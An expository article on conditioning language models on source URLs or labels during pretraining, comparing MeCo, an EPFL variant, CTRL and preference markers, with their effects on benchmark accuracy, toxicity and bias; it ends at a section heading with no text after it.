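# Steering language model outputs with source URLs placed before the prompt

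## What a source URL before a prompt is, and which models are trained to read it

A source prefix is a URL or domain name placed before a text that a language model processes. Some models are trained mostly on web documents that each have such a prefix. A user can then put any URL or domain name, real or invented, before a prompt, and the model tends to write more like a page from that site.

Changing the source URL before a prompt can change the answer of a model trained to read such URLs, even when the question and the model's parameters stay the same. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested one such model, with 1.6 billion parameters, on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. It answered 60.9% of questions correctly when they followed the domain name www.factmonster.com, a trivia site, and 53.6%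 when they followed boards.4chan.org, an anonymous message board with a reputation for offensive content. With no prefix, it scored 54.7%. Each test used a sample of 1,000 questions, so changing the domain name must have changed the chosen answer on at least 73 of them.

Running a model with a chosen source URL before the prompt is called conditional inference, and running it without one is called unconditional inference. A URL alone can affect the output because of how these models learn.

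### Predicting the next token of a web page

A language model takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training consists of running it over existing text and adjusting its parameters so that the token that really did come next gets a higher probability. For a document $x$ of $n$ tokens, the model's probability for the whole is the product of these single predictions:

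$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before the $i$-th. The quantity that training drives down, the loss, is the negative logarithm of this product, added up over all documents. To write new text, a program samples one token from the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, give the version with a label $c$ in front:

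$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

The only change is that every prediction, including the one for the first token, can now depend on $c$. A source prefix is one such $c$. It requires no change to the network's architecture, since it is just more input at the start.

Pretraining, the long first stage of training, uses hundreds of billions of tokens or more, mostly from web crawls. Corpus builders usually start with Common Crawl, an open repository of crawled pages, then filter out boilerplate, near-duplicates and low-quality pages. A crawler needs a page's URL to fetch it, so the URL is already recorded with the text. Other labels can take a lot of compute to produce. When Gao and colleagues instead had a language model write a two- or three-word topic for each document, the labelling took about 1,500 GPU hours, roughly as many as pretraining their 1.6-billion-parameter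 model.

Standard pretraining discards the source URL, as Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) point out in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. Training then treats a joke about Tim Cook no longer cooking as the same kind of text as a biography of Apple's chief executive, an example from Gao and colleagues. The model learns to imitate all of its training text, including falsehoods, offensive comments and buggy code, as Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) note in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*.

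Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may write an answer, or it may write four more questions, because many web pages list questions one after another. The chat assistants most people know have been trained further, including through instruction tuning, in which the model trains on examples of requests and good responses. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) put this later stage at the final 1% of training tokens. The URL-conditioned models from Gao's group and Fan's group are base models, so a "prompt" in their experiments is best thought of as the opening of a document. Neither group tested the URL prefix after instruction tuning.

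### The MeCo recipe

Gao and colleagues, at Princeton, named their recipe MeCo, for Metadata Conditioning then Cooldown. (Metadata is information about a document that is not part of its text.) For the first 90% of training, every document looks like this:

```
URL: en.wikipedia.org

[document]
```

The prefix is only the domain name, so a page at en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Bill_Gates is labeled en.wikipedia.org. Leaving out the rest of the address made almost no difference to 1.6-billion-parameter models, which averaged 56.7% over ten benchmark tasks with domain names and 56.8% with full addresses. Shortening the label further, to an ending such as "org", lowered the average to 56.2%. Each of these figures comes from a single training run. To estimate the noise, the group repeated the last tenth of training for a standard model on three different sets of text and found a standard deviation of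 0.1 points in the average. This estimate excludes any variation from the first nine tenths of training, so the drop to 56.2% is probably real but not certain.

The model processes the URL line but gets no training in predicting it. The loss counts document tokens alone:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

In preliminary experiments, training on the tokens of the URL line as well slightly hurt later test scores.

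For the last 10% of training, called the cooldown, the model trains on documents without the URL line. If this phase is skipped, the model does poorly on prompts that lack a URL, because every document it trained on had one. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained without a cooldown averaged 50.3% when tested without URLs, against 55.7% for a standard model. On CommonsenseQA it scored 37.2%, against 64.8%. The cooldown continues from the last checkpoint with the same learning-rate schedule and optimizer state, on text not used earlier. A 20% cooldown (56.8%) worked as well as a 10% one, and a 30% cooldown (56.2%) did slightly worse.

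The model still responds to source URLs after its cooldown, the last 16 billion tokens of training, in which the text has no URLs attached. In the CommonsenseQA comparison, which tested the model after cooldown, the choice of domain moved its score by seven points.

### The EPFL variant

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, at the Swiss institute EPFL, kept the 90-to-10 ratio and the masked loss but changed most of the rest. They added two special tokens to the model's vocabulary to mark where the context begins and ends, and put the metadata between them. They used the full URL, and when they split a long document over several training sequences, they gave each piece its own copy. They scattered the unlabelled 10% evenly through training instead of leaving it until the end. In those documents, the two markers have nothing between them.

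With mixing, any checkpoint saved during training can run without a prefix, whereas a MeCo model needs its cooldown first. Gao and colleagues had also tried a mixture, in their own format, and found it slightly worse than a cooldown (56.4% against 56.7% on the ten tasks, with 1.6 billion parameters). The gap is small enough that one could reasonably choose between them on convenience. Fan and colleagues also checked that the markers have no effect by themselves. A model trained with empty markers on every document had the same average score as a standard one, 46.7% on nine tasks with five worked examples in the prompt.

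| | Gao and colleagues (MeCo) | Fan and colleagues (EPFL) |
|---|---|---|
| Source prefix | domain name | full URL |
| How the text marks it | the word "URL:" and a blank line | two special tokens |
| Documents without a prefix | the last 10% of training | 10%, spread throughout |
| Model sizes | 600 million, 1.6, 3 and 8 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
| Training length | 160 billion tokens; 80 billion for the largest model | 100 billion tokens |
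| Corpora | DCLM; also C4 and RefinedWeb at 1.6 billion parameters | FineWeb-Edu |

All four corpora are English text from web crawls, but their makers filtered them to different degrees. DCLM consists of the documents in a RefinedWeb reproduction that a quality classifier rated highest. FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages that a classifier rated at least 3 out of 5 for educational value, so the EPFL model was probably trained on much less low-quality text. No site dominates under either filter. English Wikipedia, the most common domain in DCLM, supplies about 0.25% of its documents.

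In *Beyond URLs*, a follow-up with the same 1.5-billion-parameter design, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained separate models on different parts of the URL. The full URL gave an average of 47.7% on nine tasks, the domain name alone 47.2%, and the path after the domain 46.9%, against 46.7% for standard pretraining. They suggest that the domain mostly carries information about format and quality, and the path about topic. The full URL's half-point advantage over the domain name is larger than in the Princeton experiments, but both results can be right because the corpora and test software differed.

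Researchers first put URLs in front of documents to make training more efficient. The 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model matched a standard model's average score on ten tasks with 33% less data, and the EPFL model needed only 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion. However, when Fan and colleagues trained a MeCo model on their own data, it did no better than the standard one. They say differences in data, models and test software may explain this. Two groups have therefore found that URLs speed up learning, but the evidence that MeCo's particular schedule helps comes from only one group.

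### Zero-shot and five-shot tests

Scores for base models depend heavily on what else is in the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question. A five-shot prompt starts with five other questions and their correct answers, which can show the model what form an answer should take. On multiple-choice tests, the software usually compares the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers and counts the most probable one as its choice, without having the model write anything.

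Five-shot and zero-shot tests can lead to different conclusions about the same model. With five worked examples, the URL-conditioned EPFL model, tested without a prefix, beat the standard model by 47.8% to 46.7%. With none, the scores were nearly equal, at 46.9% and 46.7%. Gao and colleagues used five-shot tests by default but switched to zero-shot when comparing the trivia site with the message board, to bring out the effect of the URL. That seems fair for a demonstration, but the seven-point gap they found should not be assumed to hold in five-shot tests. Five worked examples already show the model a good deal about what kind of text it is continuing, which presumably leaves the URL less to add.

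### From control codes to URLs

Labelling training text by its source predates MeCo. In 2019 Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce trained CTRL, a 1.63-billion-parameter model, on 140 gigabytes of text in which each sequence opened with a control code, a short label such as "Wikipedia" or "Reviews" based on the text's source. Documents from one of its web collections also began with the URL they were downloaded from, so a made-up URL could set the subject and even the date of a generated page. In 2023 Korbak and colleagues labelled text by human preferences instead of by source, using a reward model, a second network trained to score text by those preferences. According to the implementation notes in *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), they put a "good" marker before each sentence or line whose score reached a threshold and a "bad" marker before the others. In 2025 Gao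 and colleagues returned to source labels, using URLs on modern web corpora and adding the cooldown, which let their models work without any label.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger model that was also trained with metadata prefixes. The model is openly released and has 196 billion parameters, of which 11 billion are active for any one token. Each of its pretraining examples starts with a readable string giving the content type, language, domain and source. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model also trained on predicting that string, which Gao and colleagues had found slightly harmful. The developers then masked the string from the loss, hypothesizing that the model had by then learned to use it. They say they included the string for the same reason as MeCo, to make training faster and more data-efficient. The evidence on steering comes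 mostly from research models of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

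## How the URL changes what the model predicts

A language model's training text comes from very different sources, and the next token depends on the kind of source. A model that gets no source labels therefore has to use clues in the text to predict well. The first words of a page usually narrow down where it came from. For example, a name followed by a birth date in brackets probably opens an encyclopedia article. The kind of source that the model implicitly infers is called the latent source because nothing in the input states it, though a URL placed before the text comes close to doing so.

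### A weighted average over sources

Suppose each training document comes from one source $f$ in a fixed list. The probability of the next token is then an average over the sources:

$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \sum_f p(x_i \mid f, x_{<i})\, p(f \mid x_{<i})$$

The first factor is the probability of the token if the text comes from source $f$. The second is the probability that the text comes from $f$, given what it contains so far. Castillo and colleagues present this formula as a simplified model of metadata conditioning with only two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. They point out that whoever writes the text controls the second factor, so a few Reddit-style sentences could put the model into what they call a "Reddit mode".

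Now put a URL $c$ in front:

$$p(x_i \mid c, x_{<i}) = \sum_f p(x_i \mid f, x_{<i})\, p(f \mid c, x_{<i})$$

The URL changes only the second factor, assuming it adds no information about the next token once the source is known. On this account, the model can already write like an encyclopedia and like a forum, and the URL changes how much each style contributes to the prediction.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. For two sources $a$ and $b$, and assuming that the URL and the text are independent pieces of evidence about the source,

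$$\frac{p(a \mid c, x_{<i})}{p(b \mid c, x_{<i})} = \frac{p(a)}{p(b)} \times \frac{p(c \mid a)}{p(c \mid b)} \times \frac{p(x_{<i} \mid a)}{p(x_{<i} \mid b)}$$

The odds after seeing everything are the starting odds, times a likelihood ratio for the URL, times a likelihood ratio for the text.

In an example with invented numbers, toxic continuations make up 1% of continuations in an encyclopedia and 20% in a forum. If the model treats the two sources as equally likely, it produces toxic continuations at a rate of 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%. A URL that makes the encyclopedia nine times as likely as the forum lowers the rate to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. If the prompt then adds a sentence that is 20 times as likely to appear in the forum as in the encyclopedia, the odds of encyclopedia to forum become 9 to 20, and the rate rises to 14.1%.

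| Evidence in the input (invented numbers) | Odds, encyclopedia to forum | Toxic continuations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 : 1 | 10.5% |
| URL | 9 : 1 | 2.9% |
| URL and one forum-like sentence | 9 : 20 | 14.1% |
| One forum-like sentence, no URL | 1 : 20 | 19.1% |

The URL still helps in the third row, since the same sentence without it gives 19.1%, but that one sentence more than cancels the URL's effect. A URL also matters less when the text already suggests the same source. If the text favours the encyclopedia by 1,000 to 1, adding the URL only lowers the rate from 1.02% to 1.00%.

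The example treats the URL as strong evidence that other evidence can outweigh. For an ordinary URL-conditioned model, this seems more realistic than treating the URL as conclusive, because one site can publish several kinds of text and the network learns the relationship between URLs and text only approximately. Still, one could argue that the model should treat the URL as conclusive, since it always matches its document in training. The sum would then reduce to a single term, $p(x_i \mid f, x_{<i})$, and no forum-like sentence could change the source. Castillo and colleagues describe this case for a model that receives the source as an input, and they built a model with a separate control channel to get closer to it.

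A URL can also affect predictions through the words it contains, not only through the source it identifies. The path often contains words that the page goes on to use, as in wiki/Bill_Gates. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues found that the training loss of their 1.5-billion-parameter model fell visibly faster with full URLs than with any other metadata, which they attribute to the model copying words from the URL. A name in the path makes that name more likely in the text, whether the page is a biography or a forum thread. Domain names give the model less to copy, so the averaging account probably fits them better.

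### What training with prefixes adds

A standard model's training data also contains URLs, in reference lists, links and headers copied along with the text. But these URLs are a poor guide to the source of the text around them, because a forum post, for example, can link to Wikipedia. In the formula, the URL's likelihood ratio is therefore not far from 1. Training with prefixes always puts a document's own URL before it, so the model can learn a reliable association between the two.

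Training also rewards the model for using that link. Castillo and colleagues express this with entropy $H$, the average uncertainty about upcoming text. If $Y$ is the upcoming text, $C$ the text before it and $F$ the control signal, a standard model's loss can fall no lower than $H(Y \mid C)$, while a conditioned model's can fall to $H(Y \mid C, F)$. The difference is the information about the upcoming text that the signal adds to the earlier text. They derived this for their own design, but the same reasoning applies to a URL. It implies that training rewards using the URL mostly near the start of a document, before the source is clear from the text itself.

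Gao and colleagues made up a fitting domain name for each of ten benchmark tasks and placed it before the prompts. This raised the average score of their 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model by 0.5 points. It raised the average score of a matching standard model by 0.1 points, which is within the noise.

However, standard models do react to URLs in other tests. The prefix en.wikipedia.org made the output of both of these models less toxic, though the effect was larger for MeCo. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o grade continuations from 1 to 10. Putting Britannica's URL before history prompts raised their standard 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 4.88 to 5.60, while the URL-conditioned model's score rose less, from 5.70 to 5.80. Putting a medical news site's URL before health prompts lowered the standard model's score from 7.98 to 7.79. Neither paper explains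 why standard models respond. The most obvious explanation is that they learn from URLs that appear in ordinary web text. A weak, unreliable association between those URLs and the surrounding text would fit the erratic results.

Another result from Princeton fits the idea that a URL overrides misleading evidence about the source. Training software usually packs several documents into one long sequence. When Gao and colleagues let a standard 1.6-billion-parameter model attend to earlier documents in the sequence, its ten-task average fell from 55.7% to 55.0%. The MeCo model's average hardly changed, from 56.7% to 56.6%. An unrelated earlier document is bad evidence about the current one, and a URL at the boundary presumably reduces its influence. Gao and colleagues offer a similar reading, but each setting was run only once.

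### When the model has never gone without a URL

A model can come to depend on the prefix. When Gao and colleagues skipped the cooldown, their 1.6-billion-parameter model fell 5.4 points below the standard one in tests without a URL, and the damage was very uneven across tasks. All the scores in this table come from five-shot tests without a URL:

| Training of the 1.6-billion-parameter model | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | Average of ten tasks |
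|---|---|---|---|---|
| No URLs (standard) | 75.1% | 42.7% | 64.8% | 55.7% |
| URL on every document | 72.4% | 28.8% | 37.2% | 50.3% |
| URL on 90%, mixed throughout | 72.5% | 43.1% | 63.7% | 56.4% |
| URL on the first 90%, then cooldown (MeCo) | 75.7% | 44.1% | 63.8% | 56.7% |

ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge both consist of school science questions, with the harder ones in ARC-Challenge. On ARC-Challenge, the model without a cooldown scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Scores on the eight tasks other than ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA fell by only 1.6 points on average. One of the eight, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and the score on it rose from 35.2% to 41.0%. So the model had learned much that it could still use without a URL.

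The model may have failed because a document without a URL line was unlike anything in its training. It may instead never have learned to infer the source from the text, though this is less convincing because five-shot prompts are long and contain plenty of clues. The scores fit both explanations. Adding unlabelled documents to the training data fixes the problem, but this also fits both, since these documents give the model practice at inferring the source and make input without a URL familiar. URLs can still steer the model after this change.

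### A test with artificial grammars

In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that ruled out unfamiliar input as the problem. They generated all their training text from artificial grammars. Each sentence starts as a single symbol, and five rounds of rules replace every symbol with two or three others. Each round has two alternative sets of rules, so choosing one set per round defines one of 32 grammars. These five choices stand in for the source, and the label in front of a sentence reveals the first one, the first three or all five.

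The group trained 12-layer models with the label on half of their sentences and neutral mask tokens in its place on the other half. A comparison model was trained with only mask tokens. Unlabelled sentences at test time could therefore use a format common in every model's training data. As in MeCo, the loss covered the sentence but not the label.

Higuchi and colleagues used probing to test what the models had inferred. They kept each model fixed and trained small classifiers to recover the grammar choices from its internal activations for five consecutive tokens. On the first five tokens of a sentence, the classifiers did no better than chance for models trained with three or five choices in the label, but notably better for the model trained without labels. Most of the gap had disappeared after 50 to 100 tokens. So training with metadata made the models worse at inferring the latent source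 from short prompts.

The group then gave each model the beginning of a sentence and checked whether it could finish it grammatically, again without a label:

| Choices that the training labels revealed | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
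| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Higuchi and colleagues explain the pattern with a longer version of the same average over sources. A model trained with labels learns to infer the label $j$ from the text $x$ and to infer the grammar $\mathcal{G}$ from the label and the text together:

$$p(\mathcal{G} \mid x) = \int p(\mathcal{G} \mid x, j)\, p(j \mid x)\, dj$$

Labels make $p(\mathcal{G} \mid x, j)$ easier to learn. But whenever the label $j$ is present, the model isn't trained to infer it from the text $x$, which is the term $p(j \mid x)$. If a prompt is short and has no label, the model infers the label poorly, which makes its later predictions worse. A longer prompt makes the label easy to infer, so the model can use what it learned with labels.

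The argument is plausible, but it doesn't fit well with another result in the same paper. Without labels at test time, all the models had practically the same next-token loss at every position tested. At position 5, the loss was 0.8867 for the model trained without labels and 0.8866 for the one trained with full labels. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that worse guesses about the label and better use of it cancel out. It would be quite a coincidence for the two effects to cancel this exactly at each position.

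The drop from 81% to zero may also exaggerate the harm. With one-token prompts, the models whose labels revealed one choice scored 20%, with a spread of 40 points either way. This would happen if one of five training runs succeeded on every prompt and the other four failed on all of them. Very short prompts seem to have led to only a few different sentences, so a single mistake could ruin the whole score. The probing result seems more trustworthy because it doesn't depend on finished sentences.

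Experiments on real text show a similar but weaker pattern. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues report that their URL-conditioned model improved in five-shot but not zero-shot tests, and they take this as confirmation of the result with grammars. Only models trained in other ways did worse than the standard model in zero-shot tests. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with quality scores in front of its documents averaged 45.8%, one with topic and format labels 46.3%, and the group's own MeCo run 46.2%, against 46.7% for the standard model. With five examples, all three came within 0.1 points of the standard model. The zero-shot differences are less than a point and come from a single data set, but they are in the direction that the grammars suggest.

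The weakness matters less for steering, because when a user supplies a URL, the model doesn't have to guess the source. The grammar models predicted the next token much better when the label was present at test time. If URL-conditioned models behave the same way, a URL helps most when the prompt is short.

### What researchers have found in the activations

The formula for averaging over sources is a fact about probabilities in the training text. It holds however the model works internally, so it doesn't show how a network computes its response to a URL. A network could match the formula's result without representing "this is an encyclopedia" anywhere.

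Gao and colleagues say they don't understand the mechanism by which metadata helps training, but they offer two preliminary hypotheses. One is that the model learns which sources are useful and prioritises them. The other is that labels only help the model organise what it learns, without it learning which groups are good. Replacing the URLs with random strings gave the same average score, which shows that the names don't have to be meaningful for training to benefit. This result is consistent with both hypotheses, since a model could still learn during training which random strings go with useful text.

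*Beyond URLs* provides the most direct look inside URL-conditioned models. Fan and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations of their 1.5-billion-parameter models, with the URL slot empty, to predict a web page's quality level and topic, and which of 13 writers had written a *Guardian* article. Classifiers trained on the standard model's activations were the least accurate on all three tasks. Models trained with URLs were among the best for quality and authorship, so they seem to represent something like source and style more clearly.

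This result may be compatible with the grammar study, even though labels made the source harder to identify there. The classifiers here used the activations at the 100th token of a document, and by that point the grammar models had largely caught up too. Both results could hold if training with URLs makes the latent source clearer after a paragraph but vaguer after a few words. Probing a URL-conditioned model on the first few words of real pages would test this.

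The same group also examined attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction. Across 100 documents, much of the attention to the URL went to the "https://" at its front, which is the same for nearly every page. A model trained with only "https://" in front of each document averaged 46.6%, no better than the standard model's 46.7%. Attention in neural networks often concentrates on a constant first token, so the weights are a poor guide to which part of the URL affects the predictions.

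A further experiment suggests that models sort documents by quality even without informative labels. Fan and colleagues put the same five meaningless tokens in front of 90% of the training sequences. The trained model's attention to these tokens varied with the quality of the document, but did not separate documents as clearly by topic or format. They conclude that they still do not clearly understand why metadata works.

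*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting language models, warns that a classifier's success at reading a property from the activations does not imply that the model uses that property. This limit of probing applies to both studies. Testing whether the model uses the property requires changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes too.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, did this for personas. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, up to 128 example answers in the character of, say, a narcissist, and then asked it another yes-or-no question. They also pushed its activations towards or away from the persona. Their model of the result is Bayes' rule in logarithms, where ratios that would multiply become terms that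 add up:

$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

Here $c$ is the persona, $c'$ is its absence and $x$ is the examples. Pushing the activations shifts the first term on the right, and the examples build up the second. Bigelow and colleagues held out some push strengths when fitting the formula, and its predictions at those strengths had a correlation of 0.98 with the chat model's behaviour.

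They also found that each further example adds less evidence than the one before. The invented example above leaves this out, so a second forum-like sentence, as strong as the first, would raise its toxic rate from 14.1% to 19.6%. In a real model the increase would probably be smaller. Bigelow and colleagues' result supports the general form of the account, but they never varied a URL, so it is still a guess that a URL adds one more term to the sum.

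## Lowering toxicity with a reputable domain

Gao and colleagues tested whether a reputable domain makes a model's output less toxic. They gave the model no prompt, a setting in which a URL should have the most influence. The toxicity scores fell when they used en.wikipedia.org.

### The Wikipedia test

The group sampled 4,096 texts of 10 to 128 tokens from a MeCo model and from a standard one. The prompt was either en.wikipedia.org or just the token that opens every document. Both models probably had 1.6 billion parameters, as in the group's other steering tests, and each came from a single training run.

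The sampling used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. Temperature $T$ turns each token's probability $p_i$ into

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

When $T$ is below 1, this makes likely tokens even likelier. Top-p sampling then keeps only as many of the most probable tokens as it takes for their probabilities to reach 0.9. If one token has a probability of 90% and another 10%, the temperature lowers the second to about 4%, and the top-p cutoff removes it. These settings favour typical text, so rare toxic outputs were probably less frequent than under plain sampling.

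Detoxify, a small neural classifier, scored the results. Its developers trained it on nearly two million human-labelled comments. The score is an estimated probability that a text is toxic, where "toxic" roughly means rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion.

The Wikipedia prefix lowered the average toxicity scores of both models, and it worked better on the MeCo model. Gao and colleagues describe the reduction as "several-fold" compared with "standard unconditional inference", which could mean running either model without a URL. If they meant the standard model, the reduction combines the effect of the URL with any effect of MeCo training. Even without the prefix, the averages were low enough that Gao and colleagues plot them in thousandths.

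### Subject or manners

The prefix may have worked by changing what the model wrote about. Average toxicity under a prefix $c$ depends on how often each subject $s$ comes up and on how toxic the text about it is:

$$\text{average toxicity}(c) = \sum_s p(s \mid c)\, t(s, c)$$

A Wikipedia URL could lower $t(s, c)$, making the model more polite about a given subject. It could instead leave $t(s, c)$ unchanged and make the model more likely to write about rivers and railway stations than about people's sex lives. A model given no URL or prompt can produce either kind of page, because Urban Dictionary, a slang dictionary written by its users, supplies more than half as many documents in DCLM as English Wikipedia does.

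A change of subject could account for a several-fold drop in toxicity, even if the model writes about each subject exactly as before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the texts are about subjects with an average toxicity of 0.020 and half are about subjects with an average of 0.002. The overall average is then 0.011. If a URL raises the share of texts about the less toxic subjects to 90%, the overall average falls to 0.0038, nearly three times lower.

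This matters because a user's prompt usually fixes the subject. A prefix that makes the model more likely to write about rivers doesn't help someone who wants it to continue an argument about immigration. To measure the effect on manners, one would give the model the same prompts with and without the URL. *Toxicity*, a page of Amazon's software documentation, pairs the same Detoxify classifier with several ready-made prompt sets that would be suitable, including one designed to be challenging. Gao and colleagues report no test with prompts, so their results don't show whether a toxic or hostile prompt would outweigh the prefix.

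An average can also hide a few very toxic outputs. Korbak and colleagues, whose sampling procedure Gao and colleagues copied, measured an average of 0.0141 for a standard model. That could mean 4,096 slightly toxic texts, or 58 texts with the maximum score and 4,038 with a score of zero. A company offering the model to customers would worry much more about the second case. Korbak and colleagues also tracked the worst outputs, but Gao and colleagues report only averages for this test.

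They also tried only one URL, from en.wikipedia.org, the most common site in their training data. The model had more chances to learn about that domain than any other, so a reputable but rarer site might have less effect. They did not measure toxicity under a disreputable domain, and tested boards.4chan.org only for its effect on accuracy.

### CTRL on the same prompts

An earlier experiment with source labels did hold the prompts fixed. In *BOLD*, Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) collected 23,679 sentence openings from English Wikipedia, such as "As a religion, Islam emphasizes the", and had several models continue them. One was the 1.63-billion-parameter CTRL, which they ran with its Wikipedia, Opinion and Thought control codes. The first code stands for English Wikipedia, and the other two each stand for one Reddit forum.

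CTRL produced toxic text more often under the two Reddit codes than under the Wikipedia code. Since the openings were the same, this is some evidence that a source label affects toxicity as well as subject, though a model can still change the subject after the first six words. The evidence is weak because toxic text was so rare: a classifier marked fewer than 0.5% of texts as toxic across all the models and the original Wikipedia sentences. For the 1,984 openings about political ideologies, Dhamala and colleagues list one toxic text under the Opinion code, two under Thought and none under Wikipedia.

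They suggest two reasons for the low rates. Models may seldom write anything extreme unless the prompt provokes it, and the classifier was trained on social media comments, which don't look much like encyclopedia sentences. The second reason is a concern for the MeCo test too, since Detoxify was also trained on comments. A classifier trained on comments may well miss a demeaning claim in calm, encyclopedic prose, the style that a Wikipedia prefix encourages.

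The same study found much larger differences in regard, a measure of whether a text presents a person in a positive or negative light. The table gives the share of texts that a regard classifier marked as negative. The first two columns of figures are for openings about African Americans and European Americans, and the last two are for openings about actors.

| Source of the text | African Americans | European Americans | Male actors | Female actors |
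|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Wikipedia sentences | 13.8% | 12.5% | 7.4% | 5.8% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia code | 25.0% | 25.1% | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| CTRL, Opinion code | 34.1% | 33.2% | 10.8% | 8.5% |
| CTRL, Thought code | 32.0% | 31.8% | 8.8% | 6.7% |

With the Wikipedia code, the model wrote less negative text than with the Reddit codes in every column. For actors, it matched real Wikipedia almost exactly, but for African Americans and European Americans, its continuations were negative about twice as often as the real sentences. So the label reproduced an encyclopedia's style more reliably than its restraint about people. The extra negativity was equal for both groups, so it isn't evidence of prejudice against either.

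These percentages warrant some caution. Dhamala and colleagues checked their measures of toxicity, sentiment and gender against crowd workers' judgements, but not their measure of regard. A sentence about a person's arrest or illness might count as negative even if it is true and neutrally worded. The comparison also favours the Wikipedia code, because every opening came from Wikipedia and so did not match the Reddit codes.

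On gender stereotypes, the Wikipedia code did worse than the Reddit codes. Dhamala and colleagues classified continuations of openings about professions as male or female by their most strongly gendered word. On average across four groups of professions, the Wikipedia code produced 2.94 male texts for each female one, compared with 1.85 for Opinion and 2.15 for Thought. The original Wikipedia sentences had a ratio of 2.29. Some of the counts behind these averages are small. In science and technology, for example, the Wikipedia code produced 145 male texts and 18 female ones from 4,153 openings. But it also had the highest ratio of the three codes on the study's other two measures of gendered words. A model that imitates a reputable source well will tend to reproduce any biases the source has.

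### Labelling toxicity directly

If a prefix makes a model imitate a source perfectly, toxicity falls only to the level of that source. A label for toxicity itself doesn't have this limit, though how well it works depends on how accurately someone can apply it.

Korbak and colleagues tried such labels in 2023 on a model with 124 million parameters, trained on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile, a large text collection. They marked each sentence "good" or "bad" based on its Detoxify score. To get civil text, a user starts the model with the "good" marker. In samples with no other prompt, average toxicity was 0.0011, about one-thirteenth of the standard model's 0.0141.

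The test favours the markers somewhat, because the classifier that assigned them also graded the output. A model that had learned which toxic text Detoxify misses would score well whether or not people found its output civil. The Wikipedia test is less prone to this bias, since Detoxify had no part in training the MeCo model. The two groups sampled in the same way, but their models differed in size and training text, so comparing the 13-fold reduction with markers to the several-fold reduction with a URL doesn't show that markers work better.

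Korbak and colleagues also compared the markers with removing toxic documents before training. The model trained with markers wrote less toxic text than the model trained on filtered data. Its predictions also stayed closer to those of GPT-3, a much larger model that the group used as a rough standard of general ability. It had apparently learned something useful from the toxic sentences without becoming as likely to write them. Toxicity fell by much less when the group trained a standard model further with markers, for 330 million or 1.6 billion tokens, than when they used markers from the start.

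The group then looked for prompts that would defeat the label, which the Princeton researchers had not done. They ran an automated search for prompts that drew out toxic replies, increasing the effort over several rounds. The model with markers kept its advantage over the standard one. Korbak and colleagues report that undesirable content fell by up to a factor of ten under such prompts, but this is the upper end across three tasks, and the other two concerned private information and code style. They count a model as robust if its toxicity rises slowly as the search continues, so a robust model can still produce toxic replies.

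Part of the reason may be the placement of the markers. Many training documents must have contained a toxic sentence followed by a civil one with a "good" marker in front, which would teach the model that a civil sentence can follow a toxic one when that marker comes between them. A URL appears only once, at the top, and applies to the whole page, including any reader comments. Korbak and colleagues found that labels worked substantially better on single sentences or lines than on longer stretches of text, although they did not test URLs.

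The model with markers had trained on text full of them, but the GPT-3 text that the group used to compare the two models' predictions had none. *Aligning language models with human preferences* conjectures that this mismatch explains the model's apparent loss of general ability. The model had also learned to predict the markers, so it could have written "bad" in the middle of a text and continued from there. To prevent this, the group set the probability of both markers to zero while sampling for toxicity.

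MeCo's cooldown later removed the need for labels at inference, but training with direct labels may still make a model perform slightly worse. Korbak and colleagues found that their markers left scores on standard benchmarks about the same, but the 1.5-billion-parameter EPFL model trained with quality scores did slightly worse than the standard one in zero-shot tests. The EPFL result is only weak evidence about toxicity labels, because quality and toxicity are different properties.

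URLs also take less computation, since toxicity markers require running a classifier over the whole corpus. A developer using markers must choose which property to mark before training, while a user of a URL-conditioned model can pick a different domain for each prompt. For someone who mainly wants to reduce toxicity, the markers have better evidence behind them, because they were at least tested on hostile prompts. But that evidence comes from a model less than a tenth the size of Gao and colleagues' main one, and they did not train a model with toxicity markers on their own data for comparison.

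## Raising accuracy on factual questions

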